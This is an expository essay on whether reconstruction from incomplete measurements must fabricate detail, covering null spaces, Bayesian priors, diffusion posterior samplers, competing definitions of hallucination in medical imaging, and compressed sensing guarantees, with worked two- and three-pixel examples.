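# Is Fabrication Inherent to Reconstruction from Underdetermined Data?

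## How an image is computed from incomplete data

Image reconstruction computes a picture from indirect measurements. A magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scanner records radio signals, an X-ray scanner records how much of each beam passes through the body, and a computer turns either record into the cross-section that a radiologist reads. Mathematicians call this an inverse problem because it works from effects back to causes. The laws of physics determine what the detector would record for a given object, and the computer has to work out which object produced the data. Adams and Le Verrier solved an inverse problem in the nineteenth century when they calculated the position of the undiscovered planet Neptune from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus.

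Measurements are often incomplete. A full scan may take too long, only a small copy of a photograph may survive, or noise may cover the fainter detail. Software still produces a complete image, using assumptions about what such images usually look like to fill in what the data don't determine.

### The forward operator

Most of the field writes the problem in one line:

y = Ax + noise

Here x is the object, written as a list of pixel values, and y is the list of measurements. A is the forward operator, the known rule that turns an object into measurements. When the rule is linear, A is a matrix, and each row gives how much each pixel contributes to one measurement. Some instruments are not linear. *When, why, and how do diffusion posterior samplers fail?* (Burns and Fridovich-Keil, 2026) gives the example of X-ray tomography, where the beam's weakening enters through an exponential. But the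 linear case is enough to show the problem. Even when A and the statistics of the noise are fully known, A may have no inverse, and the noise may hide the part of the signal that matters.

### Three cases

An MRI scanner records spatial frequencies, which measure how strongly the image contains each pattern of light and dark stripes, from broad bands down to stripes a pixel or two wide. These readings form a grid called k-space, and a Fourier transform, a standard and exactly reversible calculation, turns a full grid into an image. The scanner fills the grid line by line. Each line takes time, and the patient has to lie still throughout, so accelerated MRI skips lines. *MosaicMRI* (Arguello, Tinaz et al., 2026), a collection of raw scans of joints and spines, includes a benchmark in which fourfold acceleration keeps 25 of every 100 lines. Eight come from the center, which holds the lowest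 frequencies and therefore the broad shapes, and the other 17 are scattered at random over the rest of the grid. Filling the gaps with zeros and applying the Fourier transform produces smears and ghost copies of the anatomy.

Clinical scanners reduce the loss by recording with several receiver coils at once, each with its own pattern of sensitivity across the body, so each coil records somewhat different information from the same lines. Even so, Arguello and colleagues describe perfect recovery as generally impossible without additional assumptions. *A Survey on Diffusion Models for Inverse Problems* (Daras, Chung and colleagues, 2024) classes accelerated MRI with inpainting, the repair of a photograph that has a hole in it, although the data missing in MRI are frequencies rather than pixels.

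Super-resolution, the enlargement of a small picture, has a simpler forward operator. In *Zero-Shot Image Restoration Using Denoising Diffusion Null-Space Model*, Wang, Yu and Zhang (2022) define this operator, A, as replacing each patch of n by n pixels with its mean, where n is the enlargement factor. At a factor of 4, each measured number is the mean of 16 unknown pixels, so adding any pattern of lighter and darker pixels that averages to zero within the patch would produce the same small picture. The paper demonstrates enlargement by factors of up to 256, where each number is the mean of 65,536 pixels.

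In denoising, every pixel has its own measurement. A leaves the object unchanged, so the equation becomes y = x + noise. *Image Denoising* (Elad, Kawar and Vaksman, 2023) calls this the simplest inverse problem. The data alone still do not solve it, because without other knowledge about images, the image that best explains a noisy picture is the noisy picture itself. Averaging neighbouring pixels suppresses the noise but takes small details, edges and fine textures with it. A dot one pixel wide might be 10 grey levels brighter than its surroundings, in a picture whose noise has a standard deviation of 25 levels. The noise alone shifts roughly two pixels in three by more than 10 levels, so nobody can tell from that pixel's measurement whether the dot exists.

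### What the data leave open

The null space of a forward operator A consists of all changes v to an object x that leave its noiseless measurements unchanged. These are the changes for which Av = 0, since then A(x + v) = Ax. *On hallucinations in tomographic image reconstruction* (Bhadra, Kelkar and colleagues, 2020) describes them as "invisible" to the imaging system. In single-coil MRI, they are the patterns made up entirely of frequencies the scan skipped. In super-resolution, they are the patterns that average to zero in every patch. Denoising has no null space, because any change to the object changes the noiseless measurement too.

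Suppose an object consists of a left and a right pixel, and an instrument measures only their sum, without noise. The forward operator is then the single row (1, 1). Adding any amount to one pixel and subtracting it from the other leaves the sum unchanged, so the null space consists of all multiples of (1, −1). If the measured sum is 10, the object could be (10, 0), (7, 3), (5, 5) or (0, 10). It could also be (12, −2) if negative brightness makes sense for the instrument.

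Any object splits into a part that the instrument registers and a part that it does not. Wang and colleagues write the split as

x = A⁺Ax + (I − A⁺A)x

where I is the identity matrix, which changes nothing, and A⁺ is the pseudo-inverse, the nearest thing to an inverse that a non-invertible matrix has. In the two-pixel case the object (10, 0) splits into (5, 5) plus (5, −5), and the object (0, 10) splits into (5, 5) plus (−5, 5). The reading fixes the (5, 5). It contains no information about the rest.

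A reconstruction is data-consistent if measuring it would reproduce the original measurements to within the noise. Morotti, Evangelista and Loli Piccolomini (2026) explain in *Consecutive Posterior Fusion for Diffusive Recovery of Unobservable Image Structures* that, without noise, the data-consistent images are exactly those of the form A⁺y + z, where z is any member of the null space. There are infinitely many of them if the null space contains anything besides zero. Wang and colleagues treat consistency and realness as separate requirements because the choice of z determines whether an image looks real but does not affect how well it fits the data. A reconstruction can therefore pass a check against the raw data perfectly and still be wrong about everything in the null space.

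An instrument registers some patterns well, misses others altogether, and registers many only weakly. Suppose A shrinks a pattern to a thousandth of its size. To recover the pattern, the software must multiply that part of the data by a thousand, which amplifies the noise in it by the same factor. Bhadra and colleagues handle this by setting a tolerance and grouping every component too weak to recover stably with the strictly invisible ones, in what they call a generalised null space. Denoising presents a similar problem even though A shrinks nothing, because faint detail lies below the noise to begin with. Data are underdetermined whenever more than one possible object fits them, and either a null space or noise can cause this.

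### Prior and posterior

If the data do not choose among the objects that fit, an assumption must. The prior is what one assumes about objects before measuring. In its fullest form it is a probability distribution p(x) that gives high values to likely objects and low or zero values to unlikely ones. Bayes' rule combines it with the measurement:

p(x | y) ∝ p(y | x) · p(x)

The likelihood, p(y | x), is the probability of obtaining the measurement y if x were the object. The forward operator and the noise determine it. Multiplying the likelihood by the prior and rescaling, so that the probabilities add up to one, gives the posterior, which is the distribution over objects given the measurement. *A Statistical Benchmark for Diffusion Posterior Sampling Algorithms* (2025) notes that once the forward operator and the noise distribution are specified, the prior is the only modelling choice left.

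Suppose long experience with this instrument has shown that only two kinds of two-pixel object occur: (10, 0), with probability 0.9, and (0, 10), with probability 0.1. Both would give the reading 10 with certainty. The likelihood is therefore the same for both, and the posterior probabilities equal the prior ones, 0.9 and 0.1. The reading fixes only the sum of the two pixels, so it cannot help determine whether the left or the right one is bright.

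A doctor or a photographer usually wants one image, not a distribution. The most obvious candidate is the reconstruction with the highest posterior probability, called the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate. In this example it is (10, 0), which is exactly right nine times in ten but puts all the brightness on the wrong side one time in ten.

Another candidate is the posterior mean, the average of all possible objects weighted by their probabilities. It comes to 0.9 × (10, 0) + 0.1 × (0, 10) = (9, 1). This fits the data, since 9 + 1 = 10, but it is neither of the two objects that can occur. Its attraction is accuracy in the sense of squared error. Take any data-consistent answer (10 − t, t). Its squared distance from (10, 0) is 2t², and from (0, 10) it is 2(10 − t)². Weighting these by 0.9 and 0.1 gives an expected squared error of

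0.9 × 2t² + 0.1 × 2(10 − t)² = 2t² − 4t + 20

which is smallest at t = 1, where it equals 18. The most probable reconstruction, at t = 0, has an expected error of 20. Milanfar and Delbracio (2024), in *Denoising*, derive the general rule in the same way, by expanding the square and setting the derivative to zero: whatever the posterior, its mean minimises the expected squared error. They add that the mean and the most probable reconstruction tend to coincide when the posterior is symmetric with a single peak, or when there is little noise. A posterior with two unequal peaks, like this one, pulls them apart.

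The same averaging blurs a photograph. If the data leave an edge's position uncertain by a few pixels, the mean combines all the possible sharp edges into a soft ramp. Elad and colleagues take the extreme case of a picture whose top half is missing. The mean of all possible completions is very blurry and doesn't look like a real photograph.

A posterior sampler avoids the blur by returning a random draw from the posterior. On the two-pixel reading, it returns (10, 0) in nine runs out of ten and (0, 10) in the other, so each output is an object that can occur. By design, two runs on the same data may disagree. If the sampler produces the alternatives in the right proportions, this disagreement can be useful because it shows what the measurement left undetermined.

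### Where the prior comes from

For several decades researchers wrote priors by hand. The usual method looks for the image that minimises

‖Ax − y‖² + λR(x)

where the first term measures the misfit to the data, R(x) is a penalty that grows as the image departs from what one expects, and λ sets the balance between them. The penalty is a prior in another notation. As Bhadra and colleagues point out, one can read the minimiser as the most probable reconstruction under a prior proportional to exp(−λR(x)). Elad and colleagues trace how the penalties changed. Around 1970 they charged for the total energy of the image, and from the mid-1970s for differences between neighbouring pixels. The 1990s brought total variation, which tolerates a few sharp edges, and sparsity, which favours images built from few components and which under some conditions makes incomplete data sufficient for exact recovery.

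In the two-pixel example, the energy penalty adds up the squares of the pixel values, which gives 50 for (5, 5) and 100 for (10, 0), so it selects (5, 5). A penalty on the difference between neighbours also selects (5, 5), an object that never occurs. The simplest sparsity penalty, which counts the non-zero pixels, finds the two real objects but scores them equally. None of the three formulas includes the fact that nine in ten objects are bright on the left, which would help to choose between the two.

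Trained networks learn such facts from examples. Developers collect clean images, often thousands of them, simulate measurements by applying the forward operator and adding noise, and adjust a neural network until its outputs are close to the originals. The prior is implicit in the training images and, as Bhadra and colleagues note, in the structure of the network. If the training penalises squared error, the best the network can learn is the posterior mean, so a network trained on 900 objects of the first kind and 100 of the second would output (9, 1) for a reading of 10. In MRI, designers often build the physics of the measurement into the network. E2E-VarNet, which Arguello and colleagues use as their main baseline, alternates a learned update with a step that pulls the estimated frequencies back towards the acquired lines. A network trained to map measurements to images usually works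 for only one forward operator and must be retrained for a new task.

Diffusion models learn the prior separately from the instrument. Their developers add noise to clean images in many small steps, until only noise remains, and train a network to undo it. Applying the network repeatedly to fresh random noise then produces a new image like those in the training set, in effect a draw from the prior. To reconstruct a particular object, the software also steers each step towards the measurements. Wang and colleagues do this by splitting the image into its registered part and its invisible, or null-space, part. At each step they take the network's current guess at the clean image, replace its registered part with A⁺y, keep its null-space part, and add back a smaller amount of noise. If the guess for the two pixels were (7, 1), which sums to 8, the software would split it into (4, 4) and (3, −3),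 replace the (4, 4) with (5, 5), and continue from (8, 2). In this form, which assumes noiseless measurements, the learned prior affects only the components that the measurements cannot supply, as Morotti and colleagues stress.

The same diffusion model can therefore be used for MRI with any pattern of skipped lines, because A is used only during reconstruction. Burns and Fridovich-Keil explain that the exact correction at the intermediate steps requires an integral that takes too much computation, so the popular methods of this type use a simpler approximation, and their draws come from a distribution that may differ from the true posterior.

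Suppose the object being imaged is (0, 10). The most probable reconstruction shows a bright left pixel and a dark right one. It fits the measurement exactly and looks like nine out of ten objects of this kind, but it is false. Most papers call such a detail a hallucination. A perfect posterior sampler would produce the same false image in nine runs out of ten, and the posterior mean would show an object that does not exist. More training data would not help, since the prior in this example is already correct. Neither would a closer fit to the measurement, since all of these answers already fit it. With real scanners and images, the prior may leave far less undetermined than in this two-pixel example.

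## What counts as fabrication, and the argument that it is unavoidable

In *Hallucinating Faces*, Baker and Kanade (2000) used the word "hallucinated" without disapproval. They enlarged the tiny faces that surveillance cameras record, using a prior learned from frontal photographs of faces. The results had 16 to 64 times as many pixels as the originals. Baker and Kanade called all the added pixels hallucinated, whether or not they matched the real face.

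Most researchers now reserve the word for output that is false, but they disagree about which false output qualifies. In *DREAM*, a position paper on nuclear medicine, Xia, Bayerlein and colleagues (2025) found contradictory definitions in the literature. Some authors count only structures that the software added, while others also count those it removed. Some require the false structure to look real, and others include dream-like nonsense. Authors also disagree about whether older, hand-written reconstruction methods can hallucinate at all. Whether fabrication is unavoidable depends partly on the definition, because a narrow enough one makes it easy to avoid.

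### Hallucination maps

Bhadra and colleagues proposed a formal definition of hallucination for any linear instrument. The usual error map, made by subtracting the true object from the reconstruction, mixes errors from every source, including noise, a wrong model of the scanner and a wrong prior. To isolate the effect of the prior, they split the reconstruction into the part the instrument registers and the part it cannot register, which lies in the null space, and computed a separate hallucination map for each.

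To map errors in the registered part of a reconstruction, they subtract A⁺y, the estimate from the data alone, from that part, leaving out the patterns that A registers too weakly. Suppose the two-pixel instrument, which measures only the sum, reads 10 and the software returns (8, 0). The registered part of this answer is (4, 4) and A⁺y is (5, 5), so the map is (−1, −1). Computing this map doesn't require knowing the true object, and software can remove such errors by forcing its answer to fit the data.

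For the null-space map, they subtract the null-space part of the true object from that of the reconstruction. This requires the true object, which researchers have only in simulations or when they have a complete scan for comparison. Suppose the software returns (10, 0), whose null-space part is (5, −5). If the true object is (10, 0), the map is zero. If the true object is (0, 10), whose null-space part is (−5, 5), the map is (10, −10).

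A further rule sets the map to zero at any pixel where the null-space part of the reconstruction is exactly zero. This ensures that A⁺y, which uses no prior, never counts as a hallucination. It also means that the answer (5, 5) scores zero whatever the object is, while (5.01, 4.99), which looks the same to any human reader, scores (5.01, −5.01) if the object is (0, 10). A score of zero can therefore mean that the software added nothing, and the image may still be badly wrong. Bhadra and colleagues note that A⁺y can contain artefacts because it ignores the null space completely.

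They tried the maps on simulated single-coil MRI scans that kept one k-space line in three. They trained a U-Net, a common type of network that turns one image into another, on 2,500 brain images from adults, then reconstructed 69 other adult images and 69 images from a study of children with epilepsy who had had some brain tissue surgically removed. For comparison they used a total variation penalty and the deep image prior, which fits an untrained network to the data of a single scan. Neither method learns from other people's scans.

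To find the places that mattered most, they smoothed each null-space map, kept the strongest 5% of values and discarded regions smaller than 100 pixels. In the remaining regions, they compared the reconstruction with the true image using the structural similarity index (SSIM), which equals 1 when two images match.

| Method | Median SSIM, adults | Median SSIM, children |
|---|---|---|
| U-Net trained on adults | 0.84 | 0.75 |
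| Total variation | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Deep image prior | 0.73 | 0.76 |

The U-Net's large advantage on adults disappeared on the children. In one child's image it also produced distinct false structures that neither of the other methods did. The children's scans came from different scanners as well as different brains, so the experiment can't show which change caused the errors, but the effect of a wrong prior is visible in the maps.

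The maps are difficult to use outside simulations. Kc, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *sFRC for assessing hallucinations in medical image restoration*, point out that developers may not have the exact matrix A for a commercial scanner, and that splitting a large matrix into its registered and null-space parts can exhaust a computer's memory. The maps also require a threshold above which an error counts, and there is no general rule for choosing it.

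### Plausible errors

In *Hallucinations in medical devices*, Granstedt, Kc and colleagues (2025) at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) base their definition on the reader of the image instead of the matrix. They define a hallucination as a plausible error, which is impactful if it harms the device's performance at its task and benign if it has no significant effect. They exclude errors that are obvious or that users can trace to a known device fault.

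They illustrate this with two X-ray computed tomography (CT) images. The first has lines across it because the scanner could measure from only a limited range of angles, and a trained reader recognises these lines at once. An AI program produced the second by enlarging a small image fourfold. It shows two loops of bowel where the patient has one, and a plaque-like feature that does not exist. Only a careful comparison with the full-resolution scan reveals either mistake. Granstedt and colleagues say that both images contain impactful errors, but that only the second contains hallucinations.

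The distinction matters because hospitals have long experience with obvious errors. A radiologist who thinks a smoothing option has blurred a lesion can switch it off. This experience does not help catch plausible errors, so an AI device could harm more patients than a conventional one even if it made fewer impactful errors.

Plausibility is a matter of degree, and Granstedt and colleagues accept that the cut-off depends on the observer and the task. The same pixels may fool a patient but not a doctor. Severity also varies. Varun Kelkar, one of the inventors of hallucination maps, gives a slight imperfection at the edge of a tissue as a minor example and "an entire fold of tissue in the brain" as a major one in the University of Illinois' *Investigating medical imaging hallucinations*. A benign error can also matter later if another doctor consults the image for a different purpose. This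 makes the FDA researchers' definition easy to apply to any device but hard to quantify, and they leave measuring the cut-off to future studies.

### Detail transfer

In *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems*, Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues (2026) replace the human judge with a model set, which contains the objects that are possible under the prior. An image is realistic if it belongs to this set. Suppose two members of the set differ by a detail, such as a small bright spot, and the true object is the one without it. A reconstruction method transfers the detail if, given measurements of the true object, it returns something close to the object with the detail and far from the true object. A single threshold defines both "close" and "far".

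By this definition, detail transfer is a systematic failure. The false result must appear throughout a chosen range of noise values, and for at least one of those values the output must include the exact object with the spot. If a method returns several images for one measurement, all of them must lie near the false object. A posterior sampler that sometimes returns the true object does not meet the definition, however often its other draws are false, provided the threshold is smaller than the detail itself. Iagaru and colleagues use detail transfer to prove limits on what any reconstruction method can achieve.

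The definition also depends on how distance is measured. A false lesion may affect so few pixels that an average over the whole image barely changes, so the paper measures distance within small regions of interest. Even then, no single threshold is expected to separate harmless differences from false details perfectly, because the paper treats hallucination as a fuzzy concept. It leaves experts to choose a suitable range for each application.

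### Hard cases

The three definitions agree on the bowel loops. They differ on cases where the error is less like an invented object.

| Case | Bhadra and colleagues | Granstedt and colleagues | Iagaru and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prior supplies a detail that happens to be true | No | No | No |
| Healthy-looking tissue replaces a real lesion | Yes, if the lesion lay in the null space | Yes, if the reader finds it plausible | Yes, if the model set contains the healthy version |
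| The image is blurred | Yes, where the prior caused it | No, if the reader recognises the blur | No, unless the model set contains blurred images |
| A streak crosses the image | Only if the prior caused it | No | No, if no possible object has such a streak |
| A realistic detail contradicts the data | Yes, on the map of the registered part | Yes | Yes, if it recurs as the definition requires |

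Other researchers disagree most about whether an erased lesion counts as fabrication. Kc and colleagues count both "additive" and "subtractive" hallucinations, as do Ryou, Ha and colleagues (2026) in *VHA*, a study of super-resolution. Xia and colleagues count only additions and class a missing lesion as a general error. But reconstruction software usually draws healthy tissue where the lesion was, which is a realistic detail that is false of the patient. According to the review *Deep learning for accelerated and robust MRI reconstruction*, the organisers of the second fastMRI challenge, a public contest in accelerated MRI, noticed that hallucinations could turn abnormal structures into seemingly normal ones.

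Blur is different because the reader can usually see that something is missing. Bhadra and colleagues found that total variation and the deep image prior had smoothed away fine structures in their adult scans, and their maps marked these regions as hallucinated. *Hallucination-Aware Diffusion Sampling for Inverse Problems via Robust Prior Updates* (Jin, Tian and colleagues, 2026) excludes blur and missing texture because it requires a hallucination to look like meaningful content. This rule is more useful for a doctor, but it is hard to apply when smoothing removes a small lesion completely and leaves what looks like ordinary tissue.

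With hallucination maps, whether a streak counts as a hallucination depends on its cause. All three methods in the MRI experiment produced the same false structure in one adult scan. Bhadra and colleagues did not call it a hallucination, because it came from errors they had deliberately introduced into the phase, or timing, of the simulated signals and so did not appear on the null-space map. A doctor looking at the image could not make that distinction. Jin and colleagues include visible artefacts in their definition if the software introduced them, but put them in a separate class from plausible but false details.

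A realistic detail that contradicts the data is a fabrication under all three definitions, but it is avoidable because a data-consistency check can detect it.

A fabrication can be defined as a realistic detail in the output that is false of the object measured. The dangerous cases have this in common, including the second bowel loop and the healthy tissue drawn over a lesion. Ordinary blur and obvious streaks are errors but not fabrications.

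The scores that developers normally report do not measure this property well. Ryou and colleagues shrank 90 photographs, enlarged them again with six generative methods, and asked 200 people to compare the 540 results with the originals. Each person rated 54 pairs for hallucination on a five-point scale, ignoring differences in sharpness or noise alone. Peak signal-to-noise ratio, a rescaled form of squared error, had a rank correlation of 0.16 with the human ratings, and SSIM had one of 0.01. In one example, a reconstruction that had turned a building into a rock formation got the better signal-to-noise score. The best of the general-purpose scores had a correlation of 0.28. Ryou and colleagues then had an AI model write questions about the contents of each image and check whether the answers held for both images of a pair. This method had a correlation of 0.62, so people's ratings follow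 something that software can measure.

### Supplied by the prior, or false

Whether a detail came from the prior is a separate question from whether it is false. Software that always answers (10, 0) to a reading of 10 takes the position of the bright pixel from the prior every time, yet it is usually right. The phase errors, by contrast, produced false structure that the prior had not supplied.

Jin and colleagues move between the two ideas. They introduce hallucinations as details that the measurement does not support, but their formal definition also requires that the details differ from the true object. If lack of support were enough, every detail supplied by the prior would be a hallucination, including the true ones. Fabrication would then be unavoidable by definition, as it is in Baker and Kanade's use, and the claim would be of little use to a doctor, who wants to know whether the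 lesion exists.

A detail from the prior may also be very well founded. If 999 in 1,000 objects were bright on the left, a bright left pixel would be a safe inference even though the instrument measured only the sum. But a safe inference, a poor guess and a direct measurement can all appear in the image with the same sharpness and contrast, so the reader may not be able to tell which is which.

### The argument

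Once fabrication means a realistic detail that is false, its inevitability needs an argument. The argument has four premises.

1. The data fit several possible objects, which differ in details that matter.
2. The system returns one complete, realistic object for every input.
3. Only the prior or chance can determine which object it returns, so for some true objects the answer is wrong.
4. A realistic false detail is a fabrication.

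Therefore the system fabricates for some objects.

The central step is to compare a brain with a small lesion, x₁, to the same brain without it, x₂, when Ax₁ = Ax₂. Without noise, both produce the same measurement y, so a system that follows a fixed rule must return the same image for both. A complete image either shows the lesion or does not, so the system is wrong about one of the two brains.

Randomness does not help. If the system shows the lesion with probability p, it is wrong about the healthy brain with probability p and about the brain with the lesion with probability 1 − p. These add up to 1, so the system is wrong at least half the time for at least one of the brains. Changing the prior can shift errors from one brain to the other, but it cannot make both probabilities zero. With noise, the two brains may produce the same measurement only some of the time, and the argument applies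 to those cases.

The first premise requires a null space and also requires that both brains be possible objects. Bhadra and colleagues note that noiseless data determine an object uniquely if it is known to belong to a set in which no two members give the same measurements. Iagaru and colleagues express the same condition through the feasible set, which contains the members of the model set that fit a given measurement within the noise. The premise holds when some feasible set contains two objects that differ in a way that matters. Jin and colleagues say that a single observation may be compatible with many plausible signals. This fairly describes the field's problems in general, but it has to be checked for each instrument and class of object.

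The second premise describes a design decision. A posterior sampler or a network trained to produce sharp images normally satisfies it, but the posterior mean does not. In the two-pixel example, the posterior mean of (9, 1) is always wrong, but it contains no realistic falsehood. A system could also return several images or leave part of the image blank.

The third premise follows from the first two, and it applies to any method of calculation. A hand-written formula that always answered (10, 0) would be just as wrong about (0, 10) as a neural network that did the same. The argument therefore supports Iagaru and colleagues, who trace hallucinations to the reconstruction problem itself. Granstedt and colleagues conclude that hallucinations cannot be fully removed because they are "intrinsic to neural network-based methods". They are referring to the instability of such networks, in which a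 small change to the input can produce a large change in the output. But networks are not the only cause, so replacing them with older methods would not eliminate hallucinations.

The conclusion depends on the wording of the fourth premise. If a system shows a healthy brain whenever the data leave a lesion in doubt, it misses every real lesion that is in doubt but never adds a false one. Under the narrow definition that Xia and colleagues recommend, this system does not hallucinate, so the conclusion fails. The argument therefore works only with a definition that counts false healthy tissue as well as false disease.

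A reconstructed image does not indicate uncertainty unless its designers add a way to show it. This matters for another objection, that a reasonable inference does not become a fabrication just because it turns out to be wrong. A doctor who says that a patient probably has influenza has invented nothing, even if the patient has a different illness, but the word "probably" tells the patient that the diagnosis is uncertain. Anyone who still finds "fabrication" too harsh can call the result a plausible error, but the system would still show realistic false details for some objects.

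The argument establishes that failures exist, which is compatible with almost any failure rate. In the two-pixel example, software that always answers (10, 0) fabricates for one object in ten, and a perfect posterior sampler does worse. The sampler is wrong when the object is bright on the left and the draw is bright on the right, or the reverse, which happens with probability 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. If the prior probabilities were 0.999 and 0.001, the argument's premises would still hold for both systems, but the two rates would fall to one in 1,000 and about two in 1,000.

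## When assumptions make incomplete data sufficient

The argument's first premise, that the data fit several possible objects, depends on the prior as well as the number of measurements. An instrument that takes fewer measurements than the image has pixels always has a null space, which means more than one image fits the data. But if the prior rules out all but one of those images, the software doesn't need to invent anything. Between 2004 and 2006, mathematicians worked out when this happens, in a theory called compressed sensing.

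Candes, Romberg and Tao (2004), in *Robust Uncertainty Principles*, began with an experiment that puzzled them. They took the Logan-Shepp phantom, a standard test image made of a few uniformly bright ellipses, and kept only the spatial frequencies along 22 lines through the centre of the frequency plane. Setting the missing frequencies to zero produced severe artefacts. Estimating them from neighbouring samples looked hopeless, because the samples near the edge of the plane were almost 50 times too sparse. They then looked for the image that matched the measured frequencies and had the smallest total variation, the sum of the brightness differences between neighbouring pixels. This image was an exact copy of the phantom, and the method also recovered many similar test images exactly.

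### Sparsity

The phantom is easy to recover because it has few edges. An object is k-sparse if at most k of the numbers that describe it are nonzero. Few photographs or scans are sparse when described pixel by pixel, but many are nearly sparse as a sum of standard patterns such as wavelets, which are small ripples of different sizes and positions. Compression software relies on this when it keeps the few patterns with large coefficients and discards the rest. In *Compressed Sensing* (2006), Donoho asked why anyone should measure everything when most of it will be thrown away. His answer depends on "one specific assumption", that the object is sparse in some known set of patterns.

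Suppose an instrument takes two measurements of three unknowns. It records x₁ + x₃ and x₂ + x₃, so the forward operator is

A = [[1, 0, 1], [0, 1, 1]]

and both readings are 3. The objects that fit are (3 − t, 3 − t, t) for any number t. They include (3, 3, 0), (1, 1, 2), (0, 0, 3) and (4, 4, −1). If the prior says that only one of the three entries is nonzero, the answer must be (0, 0, 3), since no other value of t leaves two zeros.

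A computer can check every possible position of the nonzero entry when there are three unknowns, but with thousands there are far too many combinations to check. Compressed sensing instead picks the object with the smallest sum of absolute values, which standard optimisation software can find efficiently. In the example this sum is 2|3 − t| + |t|. It falls from 6 at t = 0 to 3 at t = 3 and then rises, so the minimum is at (0, 0, 3). Minimising the older energy penalty, the sum of squares, would give (1, 1, 2).

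### The null space condition

Whether the shortcut works depends on the null space. Let x be the true object, let T be the positions of its nonzero entries, and let h be any nonzero member of the null space. Every other object that fits the data has the form x + h. Adding h can reduce the sum of absolute values by at most the total size of h on T, and it increases the sum by the total size of h everywhere else. So x has the smallest sum if every such h satisfies

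Σ |hᵢ| over T < Σ |hᵢ| outside T

If this holds for every choice of k positions, A has the null space property of order k. *Theory and Applications of Compressed Sensing* (2012) explains that the minimisation recovers every k-sparse object if and only if A has this property, which means that no invisible change is concentrated on a few entries.

The null space in the example consists of the multiples of (1, 1, −1). Each entry of this vector has size 1 and the sizes of the other two add up to 2, so the property holds for k = 1 and the method recovers every object with a single nonzero entry. The property fails for k = 2, because the sizes of the first two entries add up to 2 and the third has size 1.

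Now suppose the true object was (3, 3, 0). The readings are again 3 and 3, and the method again returns (0, 0, 3). Every entry is wrong, even though the reconstruction fits the data perfectly and the calculation contains no error. The theorem guarantees an exact reconstruction only for objects with one nonzero entry, and this object has two.

Compressed sensing therefore refutes the first premise only for objects in a given model set. If the condition holds, the two brains in the argument, one with the lesion and one without, cannot both belong to that set. The theorem guarantees nothing about objects outside the set, and their reconstructions may look just as good.

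### How many measurements are enough

For a signal whose length n is a prime number, Candes and colleagues proved that any m of its frequencies determine it uniquely if at most m/2 of its entries are nonzero. This limit can't be raised, because two different signals with m/2 + 1 nonzero entries can agree on all m frequencies. To prove that minimising the sum of the absolute values of its entries finds the signal, they assumed that the frequencies were chosen at random and that the number of nonzero entries was at most a constant times m/log n.

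The constant in their proof is small. For a signal of length 1,024 with half its frequencies measured, and an accepted failure rate on the order of 1 in 1,024, the proof covers only signals with at most one nonzero entry. In their experiments, signals with an eighth as many nonzero entries as measured frequencies, which would be 64 here, were recovered exactly more than 90% of the time. Because the method works much more often than the theorem guarantees, users of real systems usually rely on experience in cases the proof doesn't cover.

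Donoho's version covers images that are only nearly sparse. He showed that about N log n suitable measurements reconstruct an image of n pixels about as accurately as its N largest coefficients would. For a million pixels and 10,000 important coefficients, that is about 138,000 measurements, apart from a constant factor. Nobody needs to know in advance which coefficients will be large, because each measurement mixes all the coefficients.

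The random choice of measurements matters. Candes and colleagues give the example of a comb, a signal of length n with equal spikes every √n samples. If n is 10,000, the comb has 100 spikes, and its only nonzero frequencies are the 100 multiples of 100. An instrument that measures the other 9,900 frequencies collects 99% of the data but reads zero every time, so it cannot distinguish the comb from an empty signal. A random choice of 9,900 frequencies would be very unlikely to miss all 100 nonzero ones. MRI scanners, however, skip whole lines of frequencies and usually keep a block at the centre, so theorems about individually chosen random frequencies do not automatically apply to them.

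### Noise and objects that are nearly sparse

No real scan is free of noise, and no real anatomy is exactly sparse. In a second paper, Candes, Romberg and Tao (2005), in *Stable Signal Recovery from Incomplete and Inaccurate Measurements*, replaced exact recovery with a bound on the error. They used a condition called restricted isometry. It requires that for every object c with at most k nonzero entries,

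(1 − δₖ)‖c‖² ≤ ‖Ac‖² ≤ (1 + δₖ)‖c‖²

where ‖c‖ is the length of c, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, and δₖ is the smallest number that makes the statement true. If δₖ is small, measurement roughly preserves the length of every k-sparse object. The difference between two k-sparse objects has at most 2k nonzero entries, so if δ₂ₖ is below 1, two different k-sparse objects cannot give the same measurements. The smaller δ₂ₖ is, the further apart their measurements must be, and the less easily noise can confuse them.

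When the data are noisy, the method selects the object with the smallest sum of absolute values among those that fit the data to within ε, an upper limit on the size of the noise. Candes and colleagues proved that if δ₃ₖ + 3δ₄ₖ is below 2, the error for a k-sparse object is at most a constant times ε. The constant is about 8.8 when δ₄ₖ is 0.2. They argued that no method could do fundamentally better, even if the locations of the nonzero entries were known in advance.

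For an arbitrary object the bound has a second term:

error ≤ C₁ε + C₂ · (sum of all but the k largest entries, ignoring signs) / √k

Both constants are near 10 in the same favourable case. The second term measures how far the object is from being k-sparse. It is small for objects with a few large entries and many tiny ones, and it remains even without noise.

A reconstruction can satisfy an error bound of this kind and still lose small details. Suppose the true object in the three-unknown example is (0.2, 0.2, 3), which is close to having a single nonzero entry. Both readings are 3.2, and the minimisation returns (0, 0, 3.2). The error has length 0.35, just over a tenth of the length of the object, but both small entries are missing. If they represented a faint lesion, the reconstruction would show healthy tissue there and still count as accurate.

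### Learned priors

Bora, Jalal and colleagues (2017), in *Compressed Sensing using Generative Models*, replaced sparsity with a generator, a trained network G that turns a short list of k numbers into a complete image. The model set is everything the generator can produce. To reconstruct an object, the software searches for the list z whose image G(z) best reproduces the measurements.

Two sparse objects have a sparse difference, but the difference between two faces does not look like a face. Bora and colleagues therefore stated their condition directly in terms of pairs. For any two members x₁ and x₂ of the model set,

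‖A(x₁ − x₂)‖ ≥ γ‖x₁ − x₂‖ − δ

where γ is a positive number and δ a small allowance. Images that differ substantially must give substantially different measurements. For a network with d layers of a common type, they proved that on the order of k·d·log n random measurements almost always satisfy the condition, each measurement being a sum of all n pixels with random weights. With high probability the error then obeys

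‖G(z) − x‖ ≤ 6 × (distance from x to the nearest image G can produce) + 3 × (size of the noise) + 2 × (shortfall of the search)

A better detector reduces the noise term. The shortfall is how much worse the chosen image fits the data than the best-fitting image would, and the software can put an upper limit on it by checking the fit. But the first term depends on the true object, which is unknown.

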